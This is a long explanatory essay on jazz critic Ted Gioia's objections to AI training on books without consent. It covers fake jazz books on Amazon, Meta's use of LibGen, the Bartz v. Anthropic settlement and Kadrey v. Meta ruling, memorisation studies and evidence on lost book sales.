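# Ted Gioia on AI training with copyrighted books and music without consent

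## Who Ted Gioia is and what he objects to

Ted Gioia (born 1957) is an American jazz historian and critic who writes The Honest Broker, a newsletter on music, books and culture. He objects that technology companies trained their AI systems on the work of writers and musicians without asking or paying them, and that the companies, along with scammers who use their products, now profit at those creators' expense. Many authors hold some version of this view. Gioia, who is also a working pianist and spent years as a business consultant, argues about both authors' rights and how AI businesses make their money.

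The *Biography* on Ted Gioia's website lists 12 books, among them *The History of Jazz*, now in its third edition, and *The Jazz Standards*, a guide to the repertoire. He taught in Stanford's music department in the 1980s, recorded three albums, and advised large companies while at McKinsey and the Boston Consulting Group. Gioia (2024) recalls in *The Honest Broker's 20 Most Popular Articles From 2024* that as a consultant he analysed what he calls parasite strategies, in which a business lets others bear the cost of creating something and then collects the benefit. He began as a "midlist" author, and in *the new counterculture* he puts the expected sales of each of his first two books at 5,000 to 10,000 copies, before his third broke out. His newsletter, *The Honest Broker*, takes its name from his consulting years. In *How I Became the Honest Broker*, Gioia says a stranger in a Chinese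 hotel bar advised him to find the local "honest broker", a go-between whom people trust because he takes no part in the deal. He launched the newsletter in April 2021 on Substack, a platform where readers can subscribe to writers directly, and during 2024 it grew from 86,000 to 198,000 subscribers. He says he became a tech writer against his will.

### How a book becomes training data

An AI developer first needs a copy of the book. It can buy a printed copy and scan it, or negotiate a licence, which is permission to use a work on agreed terms, usually for payment. It can also use scraping, the automatic bulk copying of material from the internet, to collect the excerpts and occasional full texts people have posted. Or it can download the file from a shadow library, an online collection that distributes books and papers without the rights holders' permission. Reporters and litigants, not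 Gioia, uncovered the companies' use of LibGen (Library Genesis), a large shadow library.

Software then converts the copy to plain text, removes page numbers and running heads, and splits the rest into tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word. Training then adjusts a model's internal numbers by having it predict very large amounts of text, sound or images. With a book, the model is given a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token the author wrote and adjusts the model's numbers to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this step across trillions of tokens. A 100,000-word history of jazz contains about 130,000 tokens, or roughly one part in 77 million of a ten-trillion-token training set.

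Finally, the company sells access to the model, by subscription or by volume of use. The finished model runs without the book's file. A customer who asks it about John Coltrane normally gets new sentences, but models also store some passages and can reproduce them nearly word for word, which is called memorisation. The process is much the same for music, with recordings in place of text.

US copyright law gives the rights holder control over copying, so the legal question arises as soon as the developer makes or downloads a copy. A developer without a licence usually falls back on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

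- The purpose and character of the use. Commercial use tends to count against the copier. Transformative use, meaning use for a new purpose or with a new character, counts in the copier's favour.
- The nature of the original work. Novels and songs get stronger protection than factual writing, which leaves a historian in a somewhat weaker position than a novelist.
- The amount taken. Training normally takes the whole book.
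- Market harm, the damage that the use does to the sales or licensing value of the original.

No single factor decides a case. Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts and ideas, but anyone may use the facts and ideas themselves. That limit matters a good deal for a writer like Gioia, because much of his value lies in what he knows.

### The fake jazz book

Gioia set out his grievance as an author in the essay *Help!—AI Is Stealing My Readers*, from late February or the first days of March 2024. This date is inferred from his *Sitemap* (2024), which lists the essay directly after "The State of the Culture, 2024" (18 February) and three posts before a piece on dopamine culture (4 March). At the time, no US court had ruled on whether training a chatbot on books is fair use.

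Gioia opens with older impersonations, which he treats mostly as comedy. A man in Vietnam has used his Twitter biography for seven years, and others have used his name and picture to sell cryptocurrency. Then a friend sent him a photograph of a new jazz book credited to "Frank Gioia & Ted Alkyer". Both surnames are uncommon, and Gioia would have expected to know of another jazz writer who shared his. Frank Alkyer is the editor and publisher of *DownBeat*, the leading jazz magazine. Gioia contacted Alkyer, who was just as surprised. Neither man had anything to do with the book.

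Gioia was well placed to know what he has reported so far, and there is little reason to doubt it. He presents the rest as a bet ("I'd wager that"). He thinks that AI wrote the book, that its two credited authors do not exist, and that whoever published it swapped the first names to divert readers from the real authors' work. On his account, the swap makes direct impersonation hard to prove but keeps the book in the search results for either real man. A search for "Ted Gioia" can match "Ted" in one credited name and "Gioia" in the other.

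Two rare surnames from one small field, with the first names exchanged, are very unlikely to have appeared together on a cover by chance, so the names are strong evidence of a deliberately false byline. They are much weaker evidence that AI wrote the text, because a person can invent a false byline just as easily. Gioia says he saw a photograph of the book but doesn't say he read it. He does offer circumstantial evidence that another new jazz book carried the name "Luke Ellington" and that one unfamiliar author had released a dozen or so jazz titles within a few months. That pace would be remarkable for a human writer. But after presenting the opening lines of three of those titles, Gioia allows that a person may have written them.

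He and Alkyer both complained to Amazon, and the book disappeared from its listings. Gioia does not say what reason Amazon gave, if any. Other retailers kept selling it, and an audiobook had also come out.

He turns to training only after this. "The AI chatbots have been trained on my books," he writes, without naming a company, a dataset or a title. From this he reasons that if a scammer uses AI to write a jazz book, the result "probably" repeats things Gioia wrote, so Gioia can be "robbed and impersonated at the same time".

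The premise is plausible for an author of 12 books in a field with a fairly small literature, but the essay offers only his word for it. The inference that the fake book drew on his work is weaker still, because it requires that AI wrote the book, that the particular model learned from his work, and that the output owes something recognisable to him. Gioia did not show that it did. He would have had to compare its passages with his own and find wording or a selection of material that other jazz histories do not share. A common account of how Miles Davis hired Coltrane would prove nothing, since dozens of writers have told that story.

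The journalist Joseph Cox got closer to this kind of evidence when he found a $4.99 summary of his book *Dark Wire* for sale on Amazon. In *A Slop Publisher Sold a Ripoff of My Book on Amazon*, he describes buying it and finding that it condensed each of his chapters into a few pages. This links the summary directly to his book but does not show that the book was used to train AI, because anyone with a copy could have summarised it by hand or given the text to a chatbot to summarise.

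### Three complaints in one

"Robbed and impersonated" combines three grievances with different culprits: AI companies used Gioia's books without his consent, their products can now imitate expertise that took him decades to acquire, and somebody deceived buyers about who wrote a book. All three may have happened together in the case he describes, but any of them could happen alone.

Gioia's objection to unlicensed copying concerns what a company does before it has a product to sell, so it applies whatever the product turns out to be. If a developer trained a model on *The History of Jazz* and sold it only as a tool for checking tax returns, nobody would get a jazz book out of it and no reader would be misled, but his objection would still apply. The fake book by "Frank Gioia" adds nothing to this complaint, which a court could decide without considering that book.

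A company could imitate Gioia's expertise without making an unlicensed copy or deceiving anyone. It could pay him for a licence, train on his books, and sell a chatbot that answers questions about jazz well enough that fewer people buy the books. It could also leave his books out and train on other histories, liner notes and reviews. Copyright helps least with this complaint, because a graduate student may lawfully read everything Gioia has published and write a competing history in new words. Gioia responds by pointing to effort and speed. He says his writing career did not take off until his forties because mastery takes years of constant work, and he asks whether AI may now swallow all of it "in a few gulps". That contrast is real, and so is the difference in scale between one student and a system that can serve millions of customers at once. But this is an argument about what the law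 ought to protect, and a reader who thinks knowledge should circulate freely once published will not find it decisive.

Deceptive books existed before chatbots. Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild, an advocacy group for writers, said in NPR's *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books on Amazon* (2024) that such books had "been a problem for years". A book with "Frank Gioia" on the cover would mislead buyers just as well if its publisher had hired a cheap ghostwriter or filled the pages with nonsense. AI matters here mainly because it makes the text nearly free to produce.

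The report appeared within a few weeks of Gioia's essay, and its examples support his claim that he was not the only target. Biographies of the technology journalist Kara Swisher, apparently AI-generated, had turned up on Amazon around the release of her memoir. She got them taken down after writing to the company's chief executive, an option very few authors have. Jane Friedman, who writes about publishing, found books on sale under her name that she had not written. The harm she described to NPR was to her reputation, because she earns most of her income from paid newsletters and classes and feared that potential customers would judge her by the fakes and go elsewhere. She said the books were so poor that even a beginner would see they were no help. The fakes could therefore harm her without copying her work well, or at all. Gioia also earns part of his income from a paid newsletter, so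 he faces the same risk.

When these three complaints are considered separately, it is hard to tell what Gioia wants when he writes that there "ought to be a law to stop this". Copyright law already covers the copying, subject to fair use. US law also forbids passing off goods under a false origin, though the swapped names seem designed to make that hard to prove. Existing law covers the imitation of expertise least, and a new rule against it would have to cover far more than scammers.

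Gioia's immediate request is that sellers disclose when they have used AI. He does not ask for a ban on the technology. "AI can be a valuable tool—I absolutely believe that," he writes, adding that scams should have no part in it. Disclosure would help a buyer choosing between two jazz books, but it would not resolve the question of consent.

He also claims, more broadly, that the harder someone has worked at a field and the more valuable their expertise, the sooner AI will digest their life's work. He offers no evidence for this order, and the way developers collect text counts against it, since bulk scraping takes in beginners' blogs and scholars' monographs regardless of the labour behind them. There is a stronger case that specialists have more to lose. In a field with few authorities, a model has fewer sources to learn from, so each may have more influence on its output, and scammers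 can exploit a well-known name.

Gioia himself later gave a different explanation of why jazz attracts fakes. In *Is Spotify Enabling Massive Impersonation of Famous Jazz Musicians?* (March 2026), he wrote about counterfeit recordings under the names of real musicians, some of them dead. He guessed that scammers start with jazz because its discographies are complicated and few listeners know enough to spot a forgery. If he is right, even musicians who spent years learning to play are vulnerable.

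## Whether taking the books was theft: pirated collections and court rulings

In the title of his essay on the fake jazz book, "AI Is Stealing My Readers", Gioia describes the theft of an audience. In the subtitle he says he "thought piracy was bad" but has now seen "something much worse". About a month earlier, on 31 January 2024, as Universal Music was pulling its songs from TikTok, he published *Nine Ugly Truths about Copyright*, which presents copyright law as a fight between two corporate interests. He writes that Silicon Valley "wants to destroy copyright" so that it can profit from other people's work without ever paying for it, while Hollywood wants protection to last forever. He trusts neither side, though he admits that he depends on copyright himself ("Without copyright law, I'm sunk"). He predicts that the technology companies won't lose, because they will spend whatever it takes.

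In *Social Media Is Now Shrinking* (2025), Gioia wrote about Meta in court to show how unpopular the company was. A Meta lawyer had told a San Francisco judge that he was worried about jury selection, citing a survey in which 67% of respondents viewed Mark Zuckerberg unfavourably. In July 2026 a court approved a $1.5 billion settlement for authors whose books another AI company had pirated. Gioia (2026) did not mention the settlement in the title of anything he published between 8 July and 6 August, although he did announce in one title that Zuckerberg's empire is crumbling.

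### Meta's messages about LibGen

Alex Reisner's *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (*The Atlantic*, 20 March 2025) draws on internal Meta messages that a group of authors obtained by suing the company. According to an extract in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, a senior manager thought it was "really important" to get books quickly for Llama, Meta's family of language models, because books were "actually more important than web data". Employees turned to LibGen, which held more than 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers by the time of the article.

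According to Publishers Weekly, Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but talks with publishers stalled in spring 2023. In *Meta pirated at least 101 of my books and articles*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus reproduces Reisner's account of the messages on why Meta gave up on licences. Employees found licensing too expensive and too slow, and one worried that buying any licence would weaken a fair use defence. That last reason is the most damaging, because it suggests that Meta avoided paying partly so that it could argue it did not have to.

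The authors' lawyers also found a description of LibGen as "a dataset we know to be pirated". Locus' *AI News* (2025) quotes it from a court filing, along with a memo that mentions an "escalation to MZ", an apparent reference to Zuckerberg. Reisner reports that the team then got permission to use the collection. Employees had rated the legal risk "medium-high" and discussed ways to disguise what they were doing. Lawyers pick the worst lines from a very large file, so the messages would probably look less stark in full, but they make it hard to argue that nobody at Meta knew where the books came from. In copyright law, that knowledge matters chiefly for damages, which can be much higher for wilful infringement, and does not settle whether the use was fair.

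Employees also said that Meta had downloaded LibGen by BitTorrent, which lets users fetch pieces of a file from one another. Written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) explains that this could mean Meta distributed pirated books as well as downloading them, because BitTorrent users normally upload pieces to strangers while downloading ("leeching") and may continue afterwards ("seeding"). No theory about AI training obviously excuses distribution. Meta has replied that it took precautions against seeding and that no facts show it distributed the books.

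*The Atlantic* published a search tool with Reisner's article, and thousands of authors could look themselves up. Marcus found more than 100 of his books and articles. A match shows that somebody uploaded the work to LibGen but does not prove that Meta trained on it, because a developer may download only part of a collection or discard files before training. TechRadar's *Meta 'stole' my book to train its AI* gives the same caution. Similarly, a search result for *The History of Jazz* would make Gioia's claim that chatbots trained on his books more likely, but only a company's own records of the files it used could confirm it.

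### Anthropic won on training and paid for piracy

"Theft" can refer to two acts, obtaining a pirated copy of a work and training an AI model on a copy, and a company can do either without the other. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on them separately in a lawsuit by the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson against Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude.

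Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training. He called the use "quintessentially transformative" (Fortune, 2025) and compared the model to an aspiring writer who studies books to "create something different". The three writers had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies of their books, so he did not rule on what happens when a chatbot reproduces a chapter. They did argue that Claude would produce competing books. Alsup answered that schoolchildren who learn to write well also produce competing books, and that copyright law does not protect authors from that.

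Anthropic lost on the pirated copies. 404 Media's *Judge Rules Training AI on Authors' Books Is Legal* reported that the company had downloaded millions of them and kept them in a general library, which it meant to hold "forever". Alsup treated building this library as a separate use that fair use did not excuse, and sent the case towards a trial over damages.

Anthropic had also bought print books in bulk, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that this was fair use as well. Under his ruling, Anthropic could have bought and scanned a used copy of *The History of Jazz* without asking Gioia or paying him anything. For an author who objects that nobody asked, this part of the ruling matters more than the part Anthropic lost.

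Anthropic nonetheless agreed within a few months to pay $1.5 billion. US courts can award statutory damages, which require no proof of loss and range from $750 a work to $150,000 where the infringement is wilful. Three people had sued, but a class action lets a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts the eventual class at nearly half a million, and the final list had 482,460 works. Anthropic would have owed about $360 million at the minimum rate and about $72 billion at the maximum, which could have bankrupted it.

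Under the deal announced in September 2025, Anthropic was to pay $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works and destroy its pirated files, according to Ars Technica's *"First of its kind" AI settlement* (2025). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval in July 2026. Writer Beware, a site that warns authors about publishing scams, reports in *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) that rights holders claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%. Typically, fewer than a tenth of those eligible file claims in a US class action. After lawyers' fees and costs, about $3,127 remained for each claimed work. If the publishing contract is still in force and both the author and publisher claim, they split the money equally by default, so the author would get about $1,564.

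Many authors get nothing from the settlement, which covers only books that Anthropic took from LibGen or a second shadow library, Pirate Library Mirror. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) explains that the books' copyrights also had to be registered within five years of publication and before the download. Some writers lost their share because a publisher never registered the copyright.

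Gioia's forecast that technology companies will not lose looks half right in this case. The Decoder's *Anthropic's $1.5B piracy settlement with book authors is a record loss* also calls the outcome the AI labs' biggest legal win, because the settlement compensates for piracy and leaves the ruling on training in place. Authors keep any claims over Claude's outputs and Anthropic's future conduct. The settlement also gives some support to Gioia's picture of two corporate interests dividing the gains. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the settlement list and stands to receive roughly $21 million. But its authors would together receive the same amount, and one Writer Beware reader pointed out that half is a much better share than most royalty agreements give.

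In August, after the approval, two law firms working for publishers appealed over fees, another firm filed a separate fee appeal, and a class member appealed over the exclusion of unregistered books and the size of the payments. According to an earlier Writer Beware post, 350 class members had already opted out. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since filed their own suits.

### Meta won for want of evidence

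Two days after Alsup ruled, his colleague Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, the case that had brought Meta's messages to light. He too ruled for the AI company, though he and Alsup disagreed about nearly everything else. Headlines presented both decisions as victories for the industry.

Alsup had considered the pirated library separately from the training. Chhabria judged the download by its purpose, which was to train Llama. Because he thought training highly transformative, the pirated source did not by itself defeat Meta's defence. He was more lenient than Alsup about the piracy but much stricter about market harm. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books over BitTorrent.

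The authors could have tried to prove market harm in three ways. They could have shown that Llama reproduces their books, but it would not produce more than about 50 words of any of them. They could have claimed the licence fees that Meta never paid, but Chhabria rejected this as circular, because an author loses a fee only if the law already entitles her to one. He thought the third argument, market dilution, was the strongest. A model trained on books can generate an enormous number of new books, which may take sales from the originals even if they don't copy a sentence.

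Courts usually ask whether a copy replaces the original, as a pirated scan of a jazz history might. Dilution is a less direct harm, which would occur if a model helped people publish a thousand new jazz histories, each in its own words, and each drew a few readers away from Gioia's. He could not sue the publishers, because copyright does not protect facts or ideas. But under Chhabria's reasoning, a court may add up those lost sales when it decides whether the developer's original copying of his book was fair.

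Chhabria used biographies as an example. He doubted that AI-generated biographies of Lyndon Johnson would hurt Robert Caro's famous one, but he expected lesser-known biographies to suffer, which would reduce the incentive to write more. By that logic, Gioia's *The History of Jazz*, a standard work, may be safer than an unknown historian's first book. The theory is also the closest the law has come to addressing Gioia's complaint that AI can imitate expertise he took decades to acquire.

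The judges differ over what kind of competition copyright should prevent. Alsup thought that copyright exists to encourage new books that copy no protected expression, and that an author has no more right to be shielded from them than from the work of a talented pupil. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because teaching schoolchildren to write does not let one person generate countless competing works in very little time. His argument is stronger on the facts, since a model can produce far more than a pupil can. But his theory fits poorly with the rule that copyright does not protect ideas, and a court that adopted it would have to explain why lawful books should count against whoever built the model that made them possible.

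None of this helped the authors who had sued. Chhabria wrote that they "never so much as mentioned" dilution in their complaint, and they gave him no useful evidence of it. He added that plaintiffs with better records on market effects "will often win". His ruling bound only the 13 authors in the case, and he said it did not establish that Meta's conduct was lawful.

### The suits that followed

In December 2025 John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and other writers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity over pirated books. Their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025), accuses the companies of a "deliberate act of theft". xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies", and Perplexity said it does not index books.

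On 5 May 2026 the publishers Hachette, Macmillan, McGraw Hill, Elsevier and Cengage joined the novelist Scott Turow in a class action against Meta and Zuckerberg. According to Michigan Public (2026), they allege that Meta copied books and journal articles from the pirate sites LibGen and Anna's Archive, that Zuckerberg personally authorised the copying, and that the company deliberately bypassed the market for licences. In the complaint, which Fortune (2026) also quotes, the plaintiffs accuse the defendants of having "reproduced and distributed" millions of works.

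These are allegations, but the suit seems designed to fill the gaps in *Kadrey*. Publishers hold sales records for thousands of titles, so they can look for dilution in a way that 13 authors could not. They also negotiate licences as part of their business, and their claim about distribution does not depend on whether a judge finds training lawful. They filed in New York, where neither Californian ruling binds the court. Anthropic's settlement sets no precedent either, though experts told Fortune (2025) that the payment would probably serve as a reference price for other companies that want to settle. Anthropic has conceded nothing on training, and its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, repeated in a statement carried by WNYC's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that training on books is fair use.

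### How far the word "theft" fits

In law, theft normally means taking something so that its owner no longer has it. Copying a book leaves the author with both the book and the copyright. The US Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Dowling v. United States* (1985), when it threw out a man's convictions for moving bootleg Elvis Presley records across state lines as stolen goods. The Court reasoned that an infringer does not take physical control of a copyright or wholly deprive its owner of its use. The correct legal term for what Anthropic did with LibGen is therefore infringement.

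Lawmakers and judges sometimes call copyright infringement theft, though that is not the correct legal term. Congress named a 1997 law against online copying the No Electronic Theft Act. Judge Alsup wrote that Anthropic's later purchase of a book it "stole off the internet" would not absolve it of liability "for the theft". An author who calls pirated downloads theft is using the word no more loosely than he did. Each of those books could be bought, at least second-hand, and Anthropic took a copy without paying.

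The word "theft" fits much less well when a company has bought the copy. Alsup found that training on a purchased copy is legal. Chhabria's doubts are about lost sales, which nobody would call theft if a human rival had caused them. Calling this kind of training theft is therefore a moral claim and needs a moral argument to support it.

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, resigned from the AI company Stability AI in November 2023 and explained why in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. He thought that training on creators' work was not fair use. He added that, even setting the law aside, it was "to me, wrong", because very rich companies were using the work without permission to make things that could compete with it. The business writer Josh Bernoff focuses more narrowly on consent in *The big AI ripoff*. He would rather like a model to learn from his book on clear writing,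 but he objects because nobody asked him.

Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training* replies that a model probably needs millions of works, and that finding all their owners is daunting for the largest companies and impossible for small ones. This argument is strong for forum posts and forgotten pamphlets but weaker for commercially published books. Meta opened talks with publishers who each control thousands of titles, and the *Bartz* settlement drew claims for more than nine in ten of the works on its list. Admittedly, the claimants stood to be paid, and registered books are the easiest to trace.

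A deeper objection is that we benefit from other people's work all the time without asking. *Kinds of stealing* (Seth's Blog, 2025) retells the story of a baker who demands payment from a man for smelling his bread. The judge lets the baker hear the man's coins jingle instead. Gioia has spent a career describing other people's recordings without needing the musicians' permission. If every valuable use of a work needed its maker's consent, there would be very little criticism or history.

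Copyhype, a blog that argues for strong copyright, responds that AI companies pay their engineers, chip suppliers and power companies, so authors should not be the only suppliers who may not negotiate. This treats a book as an input like electricity, but a power company gives up the electricity it sells, while an author still has the book after a model has trained on it. Alsup's comparison with a reader also fails, because training happens at a much larger scale. Since training only partly resembles either case, the analogies cannot settle whether it needs consent.

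Meta's conduct is the hardest to defend, however the courts rule. Its employees believed the books were pirated. The company could afford to license at least some of them but didn't, partly because paying might undermine a legal argument. The case is weakest against a developer who buys a copy and trains a model that never competes with the author. An objection based on consent alone applies equally to both developers, and few people other than authors will agree that the second has wronged anyone. Gioia's essay relies on more than consent, since it starts with the readers he believes he is losing.

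## Whether value moves from creators to technology companies

In September 2024 Gioia turned his worry about losing readers into a general theory of the digital economy in his essay "Are We Now Living in a Parasite Culture?" The essay builds on the parasite strategies he had analysed as a consultant, which have three steps, quoted by Grace (2024) in *Forget Surveillance Capitalism. Think Parasite Culture*. First, you let somebody else make the big investments in a market, such as innovation, advertising or distribution. Then you put your energy into cutting them off at the last moment, for example at the point of sale. Finally, you reap "the benefits of an opportunity that you did nothing to create".

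Gioia's examples are the big platforms. He writes that Google feeds off the news while "doing zero journalism itself", which puts newspapers out of business, and that musicians earn less and less as Spotify makes more and more. Schaefer's *The Parasite Economy* quotes a longer passage in which Gioia mentions a woman whose TikTok videos drew 11 million views and earned her $1.85 in five months.

*In the new consumer economy, you get consumed* (chavenet, 2024), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes Gioia as saying it is no coincidence that these platforms are investing heavily in AI. He says they must, because "even they understand that they are killing their hosts". He seems to mean that a company which has deprived its reporters and musicians of income will need a machine to replace them. This is a guess about motives, and there is a simpler explanation. Google would have to invest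 in AI even if every newspaper were thriving, because chatbots compete with its search engine. Gioia's explanation also doesn't fit OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not start as platforms for the work of reporters and musicians.

The third step also fits AI developers less well than it fits platforms. Gioia says that Google and Spotify create "almost nothing". That is a harsh description of a search engine, and it would be plainly wrong about a model that can write software. An AI developer did not create the books and recordings, but those works are only part of what it sells.

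### What the argument needs

Applied to AI training, Gioia's argument has four premises:

1. Creators bear the cost of making the work.
2. AI models gain value from it.
3. Nobody pays the creators for this use.
4. The resulting products compete with the creators' own work.

Gioia concludes that if all four claims hold, value passes from creators to technology companies. He supports the first and third with his platform examples. The first is hard to dispute, since no AI company paid for the decades he spent learning about jazz. He takes the second for granted. He supports the fourth with the fake jazz book and his assertion that the platforms now offer "fake culture".

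The fourth premise matters most, because without it there may be an unpaid benefit but no loss. Suppose a jazz history sells 2,000 copies a year and earns its author $3 a copy, or $6,000. A company trains a model on the book without paying, and sales stay the same. The author still earns his $6,000 and misses only the fee he might have charged, which Judge Chhabria refused to count in the Meta case. If 800 buyers a year instead ask a chatbot and don't buy the book, the author loses $2,400 a year, and it starts to make sense to call this a transfer of value.

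Even that does not quite show that the company's gain came from the author's work, because he would lose the same $2,400 to a chatbot that had learned its jazz history from other people's books. His work is the source only if the use of it, or at least of books like it, is what makes the chatbot a rival. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) finds a similar requirement in Chhabria's ruling. Chhabria wanted to know how the threat to authors would differ if developers were not allowed to copy their books. Gioia does not address this question, which is the hardest one for his argument.

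### What books add to a model

Meta's employees thought books were worth more to them than web data, and they were in a good position to judge. Their view is decent evidence for the second premise as it applies to books in general. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the narrower question of what a model gains from one particular author's books.

The researchers paid 28 writers from leading US graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 prominent authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini got the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts from each author. For 30 living authors, the researchers also bought the complete works as e-books and used them to train a version of ChatGPT further, a process called fine-tuning. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing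 which was which. They made 10,920 judgments, some on which passage was better written and others on which was closer to the author's style.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, on style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Trained writers, on quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers, on style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
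| General readers, on quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

The numbers in brackets are the study's odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. The percentages for prompted AI are derived from these ratios. Odds ratios make the gaps look bigger than the percentages do, but the reversal among the trained writers is still striking. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author, including generating 100,000 words of raw text, whereas the human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the considerable work of turning that text into a book.

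This is good evidence that an author's books can improve a model's imitation of that author, but weaker evidence of lost sales. The AI competed with human imitators, so the results don't show that readers prefer an AI imitation of Rushdie to Rushdie's own writing. Readers saw about a page, paid nothing and did not know that a machine had written half of what they read. The researchers say preferences might change if readers knew which passages were AI-written, though they add that a low price could win buyers anyway. However, the three models are now several generations old, so the prompted results probably understate what an ordinary customer can get today.

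The fine-tuned model imitated authors with large bodies of work no better than authors with small ones. More books should have helped if the model were steadily absorbing an author's voice. Fine-tuning also rid the model of its chatbot habits, particularly clichés, and a fairly small sample of good prose may be enough for that.

The study is also better evidence about novelists than about historians. Someone who buys *The History of Jazz* wants to know what happened and what Gioia thinks of it, so an imitation of his prose with the wrong recording dates would be useless to them.

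### Books that models can recite

A model could compete with a book much more directly by reproducing it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation of 200 books by 14 models whose files anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, and counted the passage as memorised if that probability was at least one in a thousand. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book.

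Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Given only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", it regenerated nearly all 304 pages. An average would have hidden this, because the model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages across the book collection the researchers sampled. Every model they tested had memorised under 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

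The heavily memorised books were often very popular. Gioia's histories have sold well for books about jazz, but he is probably closer to Kadrey's position than to J.K. Rowling's. A memorised book also doesn't necessarily lose sales. Cooper and colleagues think people are unlikely to use models to get free novels, since there are easier ways to pirate them.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method behind this figure is invalid because it counts matches of only five words, when the usual minimum is about 37, and because the prompts contained detailed plot summaries that may have leaked the wording. Cooper accepts that the experiments also produced some genuine passages hundreds of words long, but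 warns prospective plaintiffs, who had been asking about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, that a result about memorisation does not show that a copy can replace the original in the market.

### Tim Ferriss's missing buyers

The most dramatic figures for actual sales come from Tim Ferriss, who wrote *The 4-Hour Workweek* and four other bestselling advice books. *Has AI Already Killed How-To Nonfiction?* (Ferriss, 2026) reports that his US print sales fell by 5% in 2023, 13% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, and were running another 57% lower in 2026. He is on course to sell about 19 copies in 2026 for every 100 he sold in 2022.

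Ferriss blames chatbots. He describes *The 4-Hour Body* as, on some level, "a lookup table", and a free chatbot can now give answers faster and tailor them to the reader's weight, injuries and food dislikes. The timing and the type of book both fit this explanation. The business writer Seth Godin commented under the post that he was "seeing the same data".

But Ferriss's newest book in the group dates from 2017, and sales of old advice books eventually decline. He mentions other possible causes, including changes in what Amazon stocks, the end of pandemic spending habits and a burst of TikTok attention that raised one title's sales in 2024, but considers them far too small to explain the drop. Wider sales figures give some reason to doubt that. According to Publishers Weekly, print sales of self-help books rose by 14.7% in 2025, the year his fell by almost half. If chatbots were destroying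 demand for advice in general, sales should have fallen across the whole category.

Ferriss could answer that one huge hit hid the damage. Mel Robbins's *The Let Them Theory* sold 2.8 million copies that year, and sales of established titles may have been falling at the same time. That is plausible, but the same book weakens his evidence for 2026, a 26.3% fall in self-help sales in the first quarter. Its sales dropped from 962,291 copies to under 360,000 (Publishers Weekly, 2026), which accounts for a good deal of the fall. In the same quarter, sales of books on crafts, hobbies, antiques and games rose by 9.6%, which is evidence against the view that instructions no longer sell on paper. Sales of home and gardening books fell by 24.4%, which fits Ferriss's argument better.

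Publishing shows no sign of a general collapse. Shelf Awareness' *AAP Sales* (2026) reports that US publishers' revenue rose 3.9% in the first half of the year, though higher prices can raise revenue even when fewer books sell. Nonfiction is weaker, but CJR's *So Are Nonfiction Books Dead or Not?* (2026) traces several flat or falling years to the end of a pandemic boom, so the slump did not begin with any particular chatbot.

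Chatbots have probably taken some of Ferriss's buyers, but these figures don't show how many. His experience matters for Gioia, some of whose books are more exposed than others. *The Jazz Standards* is a guide that people consult one song at a time, much as they would consult a chatbot. *The History of Jazz* tells a long story, and Ferriss thinks stories and careful sequencing will hold up better. He used to send friends a few bullet points on losing weight when they asked for those instead of his 608-page book, and none of them followed the advice.

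In Ferriss's case, it is also unclear whose books caused the loss. People could still learn how to lose 20 pounds from a chatbot that was never trained on *The 4-Hour Body*, because thousands of other books and websites cover the same subject.

### Eight days of revenue

Direct evidence of the transfer is hard to get, and the money that has changed hands is only an indirect measure. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for pirating books. Fortune calculated that this was nearly a third of the $5 billion or more the company expected in revenue over the next 12 months. That is about 110 days of revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $185 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1.5 billion in about eight days.

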